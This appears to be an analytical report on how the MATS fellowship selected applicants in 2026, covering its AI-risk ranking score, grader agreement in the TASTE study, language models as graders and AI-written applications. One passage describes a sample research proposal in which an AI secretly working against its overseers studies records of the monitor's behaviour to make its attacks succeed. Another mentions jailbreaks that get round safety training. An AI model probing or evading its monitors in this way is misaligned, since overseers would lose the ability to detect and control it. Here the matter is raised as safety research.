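In the summer 2026 application, MATS also asked applicants to rank a set of AI risks and explain their top three. Unlike the nanobot test, which left out the field's own opinions, this question was directly about them. MATS scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order.

According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, the score was one way to check whether people were working on AI safety "for the right reasons". In the previous round, reviewers had rated each applicant's "AI safety motivation", as MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* describes.

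MATS doesn't appear to have published the list of risks, the wording of the question, the reference order or the scoring formula. In an invented example, the reference order could be AI that pursues its own goals, AI-enabled weapons, concentrated power, disinformation and job losses. These five risks make ten pairs, and the score could be the percentage of pairs that an applicant puts in the same order as the reference.

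An applicant's reasons do not affect the score. One who moves concentrated power to the top disagrees with the reference order about two pairs of risks and scores 80. Another who moves job losses from fifth place to third also scores 80, despite keeping the same top two risks as the reference order.

### How well the score predicted mentors' lists

Streams were four times as likely to list applicants in the highest-scoring fifth as those in the lowest.

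| Applicants by ranking score | Average score | Drew interest from a stream | Listed by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 15.8% | 3.8% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 18.5% | 5.3% |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 26.1% | 8.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 26.9% | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 30.7% | 15.1% |

The gap of 11 percentage points has a margin of error of about four points, so chance doesn't explain it. Much of the gap arose after streams had shown interest. Among applicants who drew interest, streams listed about 24% of the lowest fifth and 49% of the highest.

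The score's AUC was 0.646 in the full pool and 0.612 among the 791 empirical applicants at the stream stage. MATS concludes that the score is of little further use by that stage, but the drop is small and the two 95% intervals overlap (0.607 to 0.688 and 0.562 to 0.661).

MATS also found that adding the ranking score to the composite raised the AUC from 0.678 to 0.705. The interval for that gain runs from −0.006 to 0.062, so it may be zero. Two completely unrelated scores with AUCs of 0.678 and 0.612 would reach about 0.706 together, by the calculation used for the research-taste test. If the gain is real, then, the ranking seems to capture something that the composite misses.

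Involvement in AI safety programmes was much less informative. MATS counted how many kinds of involvement, such as courses and research programmes, each applicant ticked on the form, and this count had an AUC of only 0.525. A short online course and a year of research add equally to the count, so it is a poor measure of what applicants learned. The length of their involvement was somewhat more informative, with an AUC of 0.597 among the 1,235 applicants who gave a usable answer.

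### The discount for distant research

The composite score also favours people close to the field, but for their experience rather than their opinions. MATS multiplies each empirical applicant's research score by a number that depends on how relevant their experience is to the streams. Research skills make up half the composite, so an applicant with the top research score of 4 gets 0.50 × 4 × the multiplier for that part.

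| Relevance of experience | Multiplier | Points added to the composite |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Adjacent | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| Distant | 0.60 | 1.2 |

An outstanding chemist whose work counts as distant gets 1.2 points, the same as someone with directly relevant experience and a research score of 2.4. To make up the 0.8 points lost because the work is distant, the chemist would need to score about 2.3 points higher on technical execution, which is also scored out of 4. A perfect soft skills score wouldn't be enough, because it adds only 0.6 points.

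MATS chose these multipliers by judgement. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* tested values from 0.7 to 1.0 for adjacent experience and from 0.4 to 0.7 for distant experience. The best combination improved the AUC by no more than 0.01, and the paper calls the current multipliers "essentially optimal".

That conclusion is too strong. If most values in the range work about equally well, the data are no particular reason to prefer 0.60. The author also never tested a multiplier of 1.0, which would remove the discount for distant experience. And the test covered only people who reached the stream stage, so it left out anyone who missed the cut because of the discount.

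A single discount may not suit every stream either. In MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, the discounted research score strongly predicted who interpretability streams listed, with a standardised coefficient of 0.81, but the coefficient was only 0.10 for streams that evaluate dangerous capabilities. MATS rates policy and governance applicants separately on policy relevance and technical relevance, and its *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* reports that few people were distant on both.

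### Experts don't agree on an order

A reference order is harder to defend because experts don't broadly agree on one. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

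Each expert chose the three risks that concerned them most from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, but only 26.8% of experts picked it. Concentrated power was second at 23.5%, and large-scale disinformation was third at 22.1%. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have been picked by about 12.5% of them.

The experts also estimated how severe each risk would be. The five highest averages were all between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, so ranking them strictly would be nearly arbitrary. AI pursuing its own goals, the central worry of much alignment research, was in neither top five. Experts disagreed especially strongly about how likely it was to cause a catastrophe, partly because there are no past cases to count.

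The order also depends on the question. Overreliance on AI came eighth among the experts' top concerns but 20th by severity, partly because the experts rated severity only for risks they knew well. Even so, fellowship applicants may lose points for misreading the question if they don't know whether to rank risks by likelihood, by damage or by how much an extra researcher could help.

MATS could reasonably reply that it isn't looking for the average expert's opinion. The survey covered only the five years to 2030 and didn't ask which risks research could reduce, while a fellowship may care most about a more distant danger that few people study. But a high score would then show that the applicant shares MATS's priorities, not that the applicant ranked the risks correctly.

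### Reasons to score agreement

MATS has good reason to list "strong motivation to contribute to AI safety" among its primary requirements. A gifted engineer who doesn't care about AI risk may do useful work during the fellowship and then take a job making AI systems more powerful. MATS can't control that choice, so selecting people who share its aims is one of the few ways it can influence what they do later. An internal memo by Chris Ackerman argues that MATS should filter for motivation more aggressively.

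Teaching time is also short. MATS tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, which can mean only 12 hours in a 12-week programme. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that AI safety organisations lack senior people to supervise newcomers. A fellow who already understands why a project matters can spend mentoring time on the research.

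A ranking also takes applicants only a few minutes, and a program can score it. If MATS had rejected the lowest-scoring fifth in 2026, it would have had 449 fewer applications to consider and lost about 17 (9%) of the people whom streams later listed. Rejecting the same number at random would have lost about 20% of them. The score therefore works as a screen, but 17 people is a lot to turn away over their opinions when MATS made only 126 offers.

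Scoring agreement openly and separately also lets MATS see how much agreement matters and decide whether it should. Without a separate score, a mentor who marks down an essay because they dislike its conclusion leaves no evidence of this.

### Reasons not to

Applicants can learn the expected order without understanding it. In its call for applicants, MATS (2026) described its purpose as "reducing risks from unaligned AI", which is a strong hint about what to rank first. The highest-scoring fifth averaged 94.8, so hundreds of people came close to a perfect match. It's impossible to tell from their rankings whether they had thought about the question or guessed what MATS wanted. As with the required reading in the 2022 questions, people who follow the field's forums have an advantage.

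The score also penalises people who have thought carefully and reached a different conclusion. People in the field have argued about its framings for years. *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, written before the summer 2023 round, criticised much alignment research for basing its reasoning on intuitions instead of established scientific theories.

A MATS organiser defended a standard distinction between giving an AI the right goal and making sure it adopts that goal, but called it only one useful way to divide up the problem. The organiser also liked to picture advanced AI as an "alien god", while admitting that the picture was wrong. If a MATS organiser holds these framings so loosely, it seems odd to deduct points from applicants for ranking risks differently from a single reference order.

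The most serious problem is that MATS checks the score against mentors' lists of applicants, and mentors may share the view of AI risk behind the reference order. For the winter 2024–25 round, MATS chose additional mentors partly by advisers' ratings, though it also considered research diversity. If mentors prefer applicants who agree with them, the score would predict their lists even if agreement had no effect on research quality.

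Mentors' later ratings of fellows would be a better check, but MATS had none for the summer 2026 fellows when it recommended keeping the ranking score without blindly trusting it. Those ratings will have a similar weakness, because MATS averages four marks for each fellow, and two of them are for AI safety knowledge and "mission alignment". A fellow who shares the mentor's views could get a higher average without doing better research.

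Using only the mark for research execution wouldn't fully solve this. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that the four marks tend to rise and fall together, and that a single factor explains 60% to 80% of their variation. A mentor who likes a fellow's outlook may therefore grade their experiments more generously. For a cleaner test, MATS could ask outside researchers to grade fellows' finished work without seeing their names or rankings.

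### The complaint that programmes ask for too little

Other people in the field think fellowships give too little attention to applicants' views. They complain that some fellows finish a programme unable to explain why AI might threaten human survival, and they blame selection that rewards coding and machine-learning experience. One former MATS fellow has proposed a test, taken without internet access or AI help, that would ask applicants to explain things such as why a system trained by reward might start to seek power.

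Defenders of the current approach reply that experienced researchers already have more good ideas than they can carry out and mostly need help with experiments. Someone can build an excellent tool for safety research out of curiosity or pride in the work, without believing that AI could cause extinction. The critics answer that such a person could satisfy the same curiosity by making AI more capable, and that a fellow who doesn't understand the problem can't tell when a mentor's project has stopped being useful.

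In MATS's interviews, technical organisations mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an existing research agenda. But most of them expected people who create new research directions to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine work. If they are right, understanding the problem will matter more in future rounds than it did in 2026.

Even the critics have little reason to like the ranking score, because an applicant can rank power-seeking first without being able to explain why a trained system might seek power.

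### Knowledge, agreement and judgement

A philosopher might know every argument for ranking AI that pursues its own goals as the top risk and reject them all, while a student might rank it first after hearing a single podcast. The student would agree more with the reference order despite knowing less. Their rankings don't show which of them has better judgement, because that depends on how well they weighed the arguments.

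*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), an ERA fellow's survey of 111 people working in or studying AI, gives some idea of how these qualities are related. In the survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Yet 51% agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in advanced AI. Many of them evidently accepted the idea without knowing the term, so an application question that rewards knowing the term would miss them.

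Knowledge and agreement went together to some extent. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that humans could always switch off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

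Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from real disagreement. The survey's experiment gives that idea little support, because participants' opinions hardly changed after they read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology. A few pages may not be enough to change anyone's mind, though. People who already worry about AI also probably read more about it. Only about one in ten people Field invited replied, and few respondents were safety researchers.

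A programme that wants to measure knowledge, agreement and judgement should ask about them separately. To test knowledge, it could ask applicants to explain a risk they rank low in a way that people who rank it high would accept. It can ask about agreement directly and use the answer to match people with mentors. Judgement shows mainly in the reasons an applicant gives. An invented setting, like the one in the nanobot test, can also reveal judgement, but it can't show whether somebody cares about AI risk.

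### Applicants from outside the usual networks

In its 2026 call for applicants, MATS welcomed people whom "traditional pipelines may overlook". The ranking question could put academics at a disadvantage, since 70% of those in Field's survey had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. MATS doesn't seem to have published ranking scores by background, so outsiders can't check whether the question disadvantages academics or other newcomers.

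References give indirect evidence. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* compares applicants who had a certain kind of referee with everyone who didn't. The second group includes 412 people with no classified referee. Streams listed only three of them, so including them makes almost any kind of referee look helpful. The last column below leaves them out.

| Where a referee worked | Applicants | Listed by a stream | Listed, among applicants with only other kinds of referee |
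|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% | 8.9% |
| University, AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% | 9.7% |
| University, other science or engineering | 444 | 9.7% | 10.6% |
| Industry outside AI | 296 | 4.4% | 11.6% |

Candidates with a referee at an AI safety organisation were listed more than twice as often. A university referee made little difference. This is partly fair, because a person with a referee at a safety organisation has often done safety research. But the people MATS interviewed also said they trusted safety researchers they knew and put little weight on ordinary academic references, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". An equally able physicist may have no referee whom they would trust as much.

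It isn't clear that the insiders were better fellows. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* has mentors' ratings for 86 fellows from the winter 2026 round. The 32 with a referee from a safety organisation averaged 7.65 out of 10, and the others averaged 7.31. Once MATS took its reviewers' scores into account, having such a referee didn't help predict the ratings.

The nine fellows with a university referee in a science or engineering subject other than AI had the highest average rating of any group, 7.90. Nine people are too few to prove much, and they may have had to be unusually good to get in. Still, there is no sign in these ratings that people from other sciences did worse once admitted.

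Having applied before may help too. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that among empirical applicants at the stream stage, streams listed 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-timers. The two groups' average composites were almost the same, 2.51 and 2.44, so something the composite doesn't measure must explain most of the gap. Returning applicants may have learned what mentors want to read, or spent the time since their rejection learning about AI safety. It may also be that weaker applicants didn't reapply.

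### Giving credit for an unusual ranking

A programme can keep the ranking question and mark the reasons instead of the order. Two invented applicants might defend their first choices like this:

> I rank AI pursuing its own goals far above every other risk, because it could cause extinction. Instrumental convergence means that almost any goal will lead an AI to seek power, and a superintelligence would succeed.

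> I put concentrated power first. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Obedient AI could replace them all. I rank this above AI pursuing its own goals because making AI more obedient reduces that danger but may make power easier to concentrate. The best objection is that people can recover from tyranny but not from extinction. I doubt they could recover from tyranny if AI also did the policing. I would reverse the order if tests kept showing that advanced systems disobey their developers.

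On the invented five-risk scale, the first applicant could score 100 and the second 80. A rubric for the reasons would reverse the result.

| What the grader looks for | Maximum | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains step by step how the harm would happen | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Compares the risk with the main alternative | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Answers the best objection | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Says what evidence would change the order | 2 | 0 | 2 |
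| Total | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The second answer loses one point for not explaining how a small group would get control of the AI, and another because it answers the objection only by expressing doubt. A conventional ranking could also earn eight points or more if the applicant argued for it well. Graders shouldn't see how closely an answer matches the reference order while marking. Like Cooper and colleagues' raters, they can judge an argument's strength without sharing its conclusion.

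To make applicants less likely to read the question in different ways, a programme could ask which risk an extra researcher could do most to reduce over the next ten years, and define each risk in a sentence or two. It could adapt the definitions of all 24 risks on MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the website for the expert survey.

Marking reasons takes longer than comparing two lists. At three minutes each, reading explanations from all 2,203 applicants in 2026 would have taken about 110 hours. If MATS used the ranking score as a screen, it could read only the explanations of people it was about to reject, which would have taken about 22 hours for the lowest-scoring fifth.

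Applicants could learn to score well on this rubric too, by adding an objection and a sentence about what would change their mind to every answer. An interviewer could check for this by asking the second applicant which test result would come closest to changing their mind, and why existing results haven't.

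## How far experienced researchers agree when they grade proposals

A rubric is only useful if different graders would give the same answer similar marks. The best evidence on this for AI safety research proposals comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which compared language models' judgments of proposals with those of experienced researchers. The researchers disagreed with each other a great deal.

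### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

The ten researchers came from MATS and Constellation. They had worked in technical AI safety for six months to four years, so some had little more experience than a strong applicant.

Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from early 2026, wrote the proposals. Baig and colleagues gave it 93 real proposals that full-time researchers had pitched to fellows in Anthropic's own four-month programme, and asked it to infer the questions that might have prompted them. They added some questions of their own and kept 45. The model wrote 80 proposals for each question, and a series of mostly automated filters cut each set of 80 to three.

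One question is how to anticipate attacks by an AI secretly working against its overseers when nobody has designed tests for those attacks. One answer is to give such an AI records of its earlier work inside the monitoring system, which might reveal how the monitor behaves, and then measure whether its attacks succeed more often.

Each researcher gave every proposal three scores from 1 to 5: one for the problem, research question and intended result, one for the approach, and one for the proposal overall. The overall score mattered most, and the rubric described each level. Researchers also rated their confidence in judging each question's proposals as weak, medium or strong, and could add comments.

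| Overall score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | An idea at the level of a full-time, experienced alignment researcher |
| 4 | A research fellow's idea on a good day |
| 3 | An idea that a research fellow might pitch over lunch |
| 2 | Surprisingly good for a language model, but weak for a person |
| 1 | A typical language model's idea |

Baig and colleagues asked the researchers to imagine they were choosing projects for fellows. The researchers were to overlook easily fixed flaws, such as a poor choice of dataset, and mark down ideas that a well-known paper had already covered. They were also to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, because Baig and colleagues thought all the proposals did that well enough.

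Four researchers graded the proposals for each question. They first worked alone, with 90 minutes for every five questions, or about six minutes per proposal. Then they split into pairs, discussed the same five questions for an hour, and revised their individual scores.

### Agreement before and after discussion

To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues took each case where a researcher had scored one proposal higher than another for the same question. They checked whether the two researchers in the other pair, who had not been part of that discussion, preferred the same proposal. They did not count ties.

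| Judgements compared with other researchers' | Agreement | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 328 |
| All, after discussion | 49% | 285 |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% | 70 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 58 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% | 18 |

The first two figures are no better than chance, so discussion without the confidence filter did not help. The 83% is 15 agreements in only 18 comparisons, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 94%.

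Researchers' confidence in their judgements clearly predicted agreement with others only after they had talked to a colleague. Before the discussion, judgements made with strong confidence matched other researchers' judgements about seven percentage points more often than the rest did, a difference that could easily be chance. Afterwards the gap was 24 points, with a margin of error of about 14. Researchers may have learned from the discussion which of their opinions to trust, even where it didn't bring their judgements closer to the other pair's.

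The case for discussion itself is weaker. Baig and colleagues argue that discussion adds something averaging doesn't, because averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57% agreement. But the differences between 57%, 59% and 68% are all within the margin of error for samples this small. One researcher also supplied 30 of the 58 confident comparisons and agreed with others 62% of the time, while the other six contributors had a combined agreement of 75%.

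### What the researchers disagreed about

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model summarise 129 disagreements and sort them by their main cause.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
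| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

In one case, a researcher preferred a proposal to check whether jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, leave detectable side effects. She thought it was a simple and necessary first step. Her partner thought it merely did what the question asked, and preferred a different proposal because there was some evidence from earlier research that it might work. After discussion, she gave both proposals a 3 but still slightly preferred the jailbreak one, and he didn't change his ranking.

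More reading time wouldn't have settled that disagreement, because the two graders wanted different things from a proposal. But about a third of the disagreements come from misreading, confusing text or ignorance of earlier work, and a second look or a colleague's remark can correct those. Applicants can help by writing clearly and naming the closest earlier study.

### An application read once by one mentor

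Agreement of 53% doesn't mean that each grader is right only 53% of the time. Suppose that one of two proposals really is better, and that each of two readers independently picks it with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

On these assumptions, if readers agree 53% of the time, a mentor who reads two such proposals once, alone, picks the better one about 62% of the time. If they agree 68% of the time, the figure is 80%. These estimates are too high if readers share the same prejudices, because they would then agree even when they are wrong.

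The problem is worse when different people read different applicants and a programme compares their scores. Baig and colleagues simulated this by taking two proposals for different questions and separately drawing a comparison score for each from the researchers who had graded it. Agreement was 64% for strong-confidence judgements after discussion and 79% when the scores were at least two points apart. For every other level of confidence, it was between 49% and 51%. A 4 from one reader and a 3 from another are therefore very weak evidence of which applicant wrote the better proposal.

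### Why applicants' answers may be easier to grade

The proposals in the study were probably more alike than applicants' answers are, because the same model wrote all of them and the filters removed most of the weak ones. Of the researchers' 1,071 overall scores, 72% were a 2 or a 3, and only 20 were a 5. A mentor comparing a vague paragraph with a careful experimental plan has an easier choice than these researchers did.

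Some evidence counts against this explanation. In a separate exercise, Baig and colleagues had researchers compare the model's proposals with paraphrased proposals from full-time researchers, and agreement was still around 50%. They attribute the low agreement to a lack of time and discussion. Even if applicants' answers do vary more, the hardest choices are between several good answers, as they are with critiques.

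Mentors also usually set questions in their own specialism, which should make their judgement more reliable than that of these researchers, who sometimes graded proposals from areas they didn't know well. And mentors are choosing a person, whereas the study's rubric covered only the project. An applicant may propose a project that would fail but foresee exactly how, which is a good sign about the applicant even though the project is weak.

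Most importantly, mentors may disagree because each wants someone who suits a particular stream, which isn't necessarily an error. For example, MATS found that Roger Grosse's ranking of candidates closely followed research skills (rank correlation 0.82 across eight people), while Stephen Casper's followed machine-learning engineering (0.87 across six). These were the highest correlations among several attributes, and the lists were very short, so luck may have exaggerated them.

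Mentors share some standards. MATS reports that in summer 2026, applicants with higher composite scores tended to appear on more streams' lists, though the correlation was only 0.25. For a mentor who mainly wants fit, grading the same answers again a month later and seeing how many choices change would test reliability better than checking agreement with colleagues.

### Reviewers outside AI safety

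Agreement about research ideas is low in other fields too. For an earlier study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 79 researchers in natural language processing to review ideas by other experts and by a language model. The reviewers spent about 32 minutes on each review, roughly five times as long as the safety researchers had to grade each proposal on their own.

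One study measured agreement by splitting the reviewers of each idea into two halves, using one half's scores to pick out the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checking whether the other half's scores put those ideas on the same side. The result was 56.1%, compared with 50% by chance. The same measure gives 66.0% for reviewers of finished papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in 2021, and 71.9% for a set of papers on language models submitted to ICLR, another large AI conference, in 2024. Reviewers should agree even less when choosing between any two ideas, because that is harder than separating the best quarter from the worst.

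The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting (0.85) and novel (0.73) they found an idea, but hardly at all with how feasible they thought it was (0.10). A fellowship that wants projects to finish in 12 weeks should therefore decide how much feasibility counts and ask graders to rate it separately. Excitement is also a doubtful guide, since Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, found that ideas rated higher at first can lose that advantage once researchers carry them out.

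Student proposals are closer to what fellowship applicants write. For *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) collected 70 one-page proposals from 35 student teams, who answered set questions about language processing and machine learning. Individual reviewers agreed with the reviewers' average about which of two proposals was better 83.1% of the time, and about which proposal was best for 70% of the questions.

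That looks far better than 53%, partly because the average includes each reviewer's own ranking, which raises the figure, as it did for Wen and colleagues' experts. The students' proposals probably also varied more in quality than the filtered ones from the language model, so agreement about applicants' answers may lie between the two results.

### How well language models grade proposals

If people are this inconsistent, a language model might do as well with much less effort. To test this, Baig and colleagues chose 92 pairs of proposals in which at least one researcher thought one was clearly better, meaning that the researcher had scored the two at least two points apart and had strong confidence after discussion. They used no proposal in more than ten pairs.

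The researchers themselves achieved about 77% on these pairs, estimated from the scores of people who hadn't discussed the proposals with the researcher who chose the winner. The figure rose to 83% when Baig and colleagues counted only pairs where another researcher had graded both proposals, but only 50 of the 92 pairs met that condition. Both figures are for pairs where the choice was unusually clear, and one researcher's preferences decided the winner in 38 of the 92.

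Nineteen language models took the same test. Fable 5, an Anthropic model released in June 2026, scored highest at 60%, and the weakest scored 41%. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points. If all 19 had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average, so the top score alone is weak evidence that any of them has research taste. Fable 5's improvement from 48% to 60% when it reasoned more before answering is slightly better evidence.

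The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models, because each person had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while the models were used without any such discussion.

#### What swayed the models

Some models gave different judgments when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order. The most affected model's stated probability that a given proposal was better moved by 25 percentage points on average. Fable 5's moved by about four, no more than when it answered the same question again. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, and a fellowship that uses a model to compare applicants should do the same.

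The models also seem to have favored proposals that answered the question closely, although their instructions repeated the rubric's advice to ignore that. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 matched the researchers only 31% of the time, compared with 69% on the other 74 pairs. Hiding the question raised the average score of five leading models on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

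This matters for fellowships because applicants to the same stream usually answer the same question. If a mentor wants a direct answer, though, the habit would do less harm than it did in the study.

Giving the models examples of the researchers' past scores helped some models but not others. The models' explanations show that they often learned crude rules, such as that one researcher tends to mark down projects built on artificial data. Baig and colleagues see this as a failure because they wanted general research judgement. Such a rule might help a mentor who cares about fit to sort applications, but it would penalise a good proposal that uses a method the mentor usually dislikes.

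#### Studies with better results for models

Other researchers have found models much closer to human graders. In *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three experts and several models scored 72 AI research ideas written by language models. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts and a set of models scored the same 50 model-written proposals. The table compares the best model in each study with the human graders.

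| Study | Measure | People with people | Best model with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* | Same side for top and bottom quarters | 56.1% | 53.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Same order as the reviewers' average | 83.1% | 80.5% |
| Baig and colleagues | Same choice on 92 clear pairs | 77% | 60% |
| *IdeaScientist* | Correlation between scores | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Liu and colleagues | Correlation between scores | 0.57 | 0.59 |

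The correlations can be converted roughly to percentages. If scores follow a bell curve, two graders whose scores correlate at r prefer the same proposal in ½ + arcsin(r)/π of pairs. For 0.57 that is about 69%, well above the safety researchers' 53%. Liu and colleagues used ideas from six systems on 12 topics, so the ideas probably varied more in quality. GPT-6 Astra, which did best in their study, is also newer than any model that Baig and colleagues tested.

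In *IdeaScientist*, the best model came close to one expert's standard but did not quite reach it, even though its 0.59 is higher than the experts' 0.56. The 0.56 measures how well one expert agreed with another, while the 0.59 measures how well the model agreed with the two experts' average, which is easier to match because some of their individual errors cancel out. A third expert as good as the first two would be expected to reach about 0.63 against that average (0.56/√((1 + 0.56)/2)).

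*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports that a model's verdict matched an individual expert's 68% of the time, more often than two experts matched each other. But the test covered only ten pairs of completed research reports, which are easier to judge than plans. Models may also do better with critiques, where Cooper and colleagues think the best models are starting to approach expert performance.

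A model can give scores close to those of human reviewers and still rank proposals differently. In Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1's scores were closer to the reviewers' average than a typical individual reviewer's were, but it agreed with the reviewers about the best proposal for only 55% of the questions, compared with 70% for individual people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed slightly more often, at 60%, but scored proposals 0.83 points too low on average. With a pass mark based on human scores, it would have rejected many acceptable proposals.

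Chen and colleagues also report that GPT-4.1 favoured proposals from teams that had worked with AI. It scored them 0.18 points higher than other proposals, while the human reviewers scored them 0.04 points higher. The difference between those gaps could easily be due to chance, so the bias is possible but not established.

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* warns that even a model that agrees with human graders as well as they agree with each other may be "trading variance for bias". Human graders make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one mentor misjudges may do well with another. If a central model makes the same mistake every time, the applicants it misjudges won't benefit from applying to more streams.

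### MATS's model-made recommendations

The language model that advised MATS's streams in summer 2026 read whole applications, including the CV, not just research proposals. It recommended advancing nearly everyone, and MATS reports that streams listed the applicant in only 3% of those cases. Streams had room for only a few people, so with that many recommendations the percentage would have been low even if the advice had been perfect.

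A fairer measure is how often the model gave a stronger recommendation to someone the stream listed than to someone it didn't. With ties counted as half, MATS's totals give an AUC of about 0.64, similar to the figures for the research-taste test and for the composite among the same people. Some of this agreement may come from the model's recommendations, because streams could read them before they decided.

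The advice was more useful to some streams than to others.

| Stream | Advised to advance | Advised to reject | Listed by the stream | Listed despite advice to reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mauricio Baker | 358 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Lee Sharkey | 385 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Abram Demski | 49 | 11 | 13 | 0 |
| Jeff Alstott | 152 | 11 | 25 | 3 |
| Peter Henderson | 53 | 242 | 5 | 2 |

The model recommended advancing every applicant to Baker's stream, so only the difference between "strong" and "lean" could help him choose. In Henderson's stream, following its recommendations would have removed 82% of the applicants, including two of the five he wanted. Alstott listed a higher share of the applicants the model recommended rejecting (three of 11, or 27%) than of those it recommended advancing (22 of 152, or 14%), though with so few cases this may be due to chance.

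Streams listed only six of the 803 people the model advised against, so MATS concludes that its rejections are highly accurate. But streams listed just 3% of the people it favoured, so most rejections would have looked accurate whoever made them. All six exceptions came from Alstott's, Henderson's and Janet Egan's streams. MATS could ask those mentors what they saw in the applicants before relying on the model to reject anyone.

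### More reliable grading

The simplest improvement is to add a second reader who grades the answers without seeing the first reader's scores. If two readers judge independently and each picks the better of two proposals 62% of the time, they are right about 73% of the time when they agree. They will agree in only about half the cases, so a programme also needs a way to decide the rest.

Mentors don't have time to read every application twice. Lee Sharkey's stream drew 396 applications in summer 2026, and reading each one once for six minutes would take about 40 hours. A second reader could read only the 40 applications closest to the cut-off, which would add four hours. Someone who works with the mentor, such as a former fellow, would be a good second reader because they know what the project needs.

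Readers should also record how confident they are in each grade. In the TASTE study, people were strongly confident in only a fifth of the comparisons they made after discussion, and only those comparisons matched other researchers' judgements clearly more often than chance. When a reader has little confidence in a grade, the programme can give the written answer less weight and use an interview or a work test to decide.

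Discussion is most useful when two readers' scores differ by two points or more. The readers can first check whether either of them misread the answer or missed an earlier study, since those mistakes are quick to correct. If they disagree about whether a technique will work, the mentor can ask the applicant about it in an interview. Differences over novelty and tractability are easier to prevent than to resolve, so readers can agree on how much weight to give each before anyone starts reading. If they still disagree, they should keep their separate scores, because an average would hide that one of them saw something exceptional.

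A language model can serve as an extra reader if the human graders don't see its score until they have finished. If it rates an answer much higher than they did, someone could read that answer again. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of having models grade open-ended answers and found that a single plain rubric worked best. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria made the grading worse. They tested essays, biology answers and responses to harmful requests, not research proposals, and they advise checking any such grader against experts before using it.

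A fellowship could do that with answers from an earlier round. Two mentors would regrade 50 of them without seeing the names or outcomes, and the programme would compare their scores with each other, with the model's and with the original scores.

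## Answers written with AI

Even careful grading measures an applicant's ability only if the applicant did the thinking. Applicants write most of these answers at home, and a language model can produce a fluent proposal or critique in seconds.

Asking applicants for more detail doesn't help much, because a language model can supply it. An applicant could paste in a mentor's paper on lie detectors and ask for a 250-word follow-up proposal that names two models, sets a score for success and gives a reason to stop early. Before language models, those specifics were good evidence that someone had thought an idea through.

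The ideas can be respectable too, as some of the model-written proposals in Baig and colleagues' study were. An applicant who picked the best of a model's many suggestions without help would be showing some research taste, but a mentor who saw only the chosen proposal couldn't tell whether the applicant had done that.

### How much AI text MATS found

In its summer 2026 round, MATS ran applicants' writing through Pangram, a tool that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, on a scale from 0 (human-written) to 1 (very probably AI-generated). MATS flagged texts that scored 0.9 or more. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%) had at least one flagged text.

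| Text | Number checked | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the top three AI risks | 1,977 | 21.8% |
| Empirical essay, option A | 516 | 38.0% |
| Empirical essay, option B | 1,072 | 33.4% |
| Policy and strategy essay, option A | 116 | 42.2% |
| Policy and strategy essay, option B | 291 | 44.0% |
| Technical governance essay, option A | 111 | 51.4% |
| Technical governance essay, option B | 236 | 50.8% |
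| First writing sample | 378 | 7.1% |
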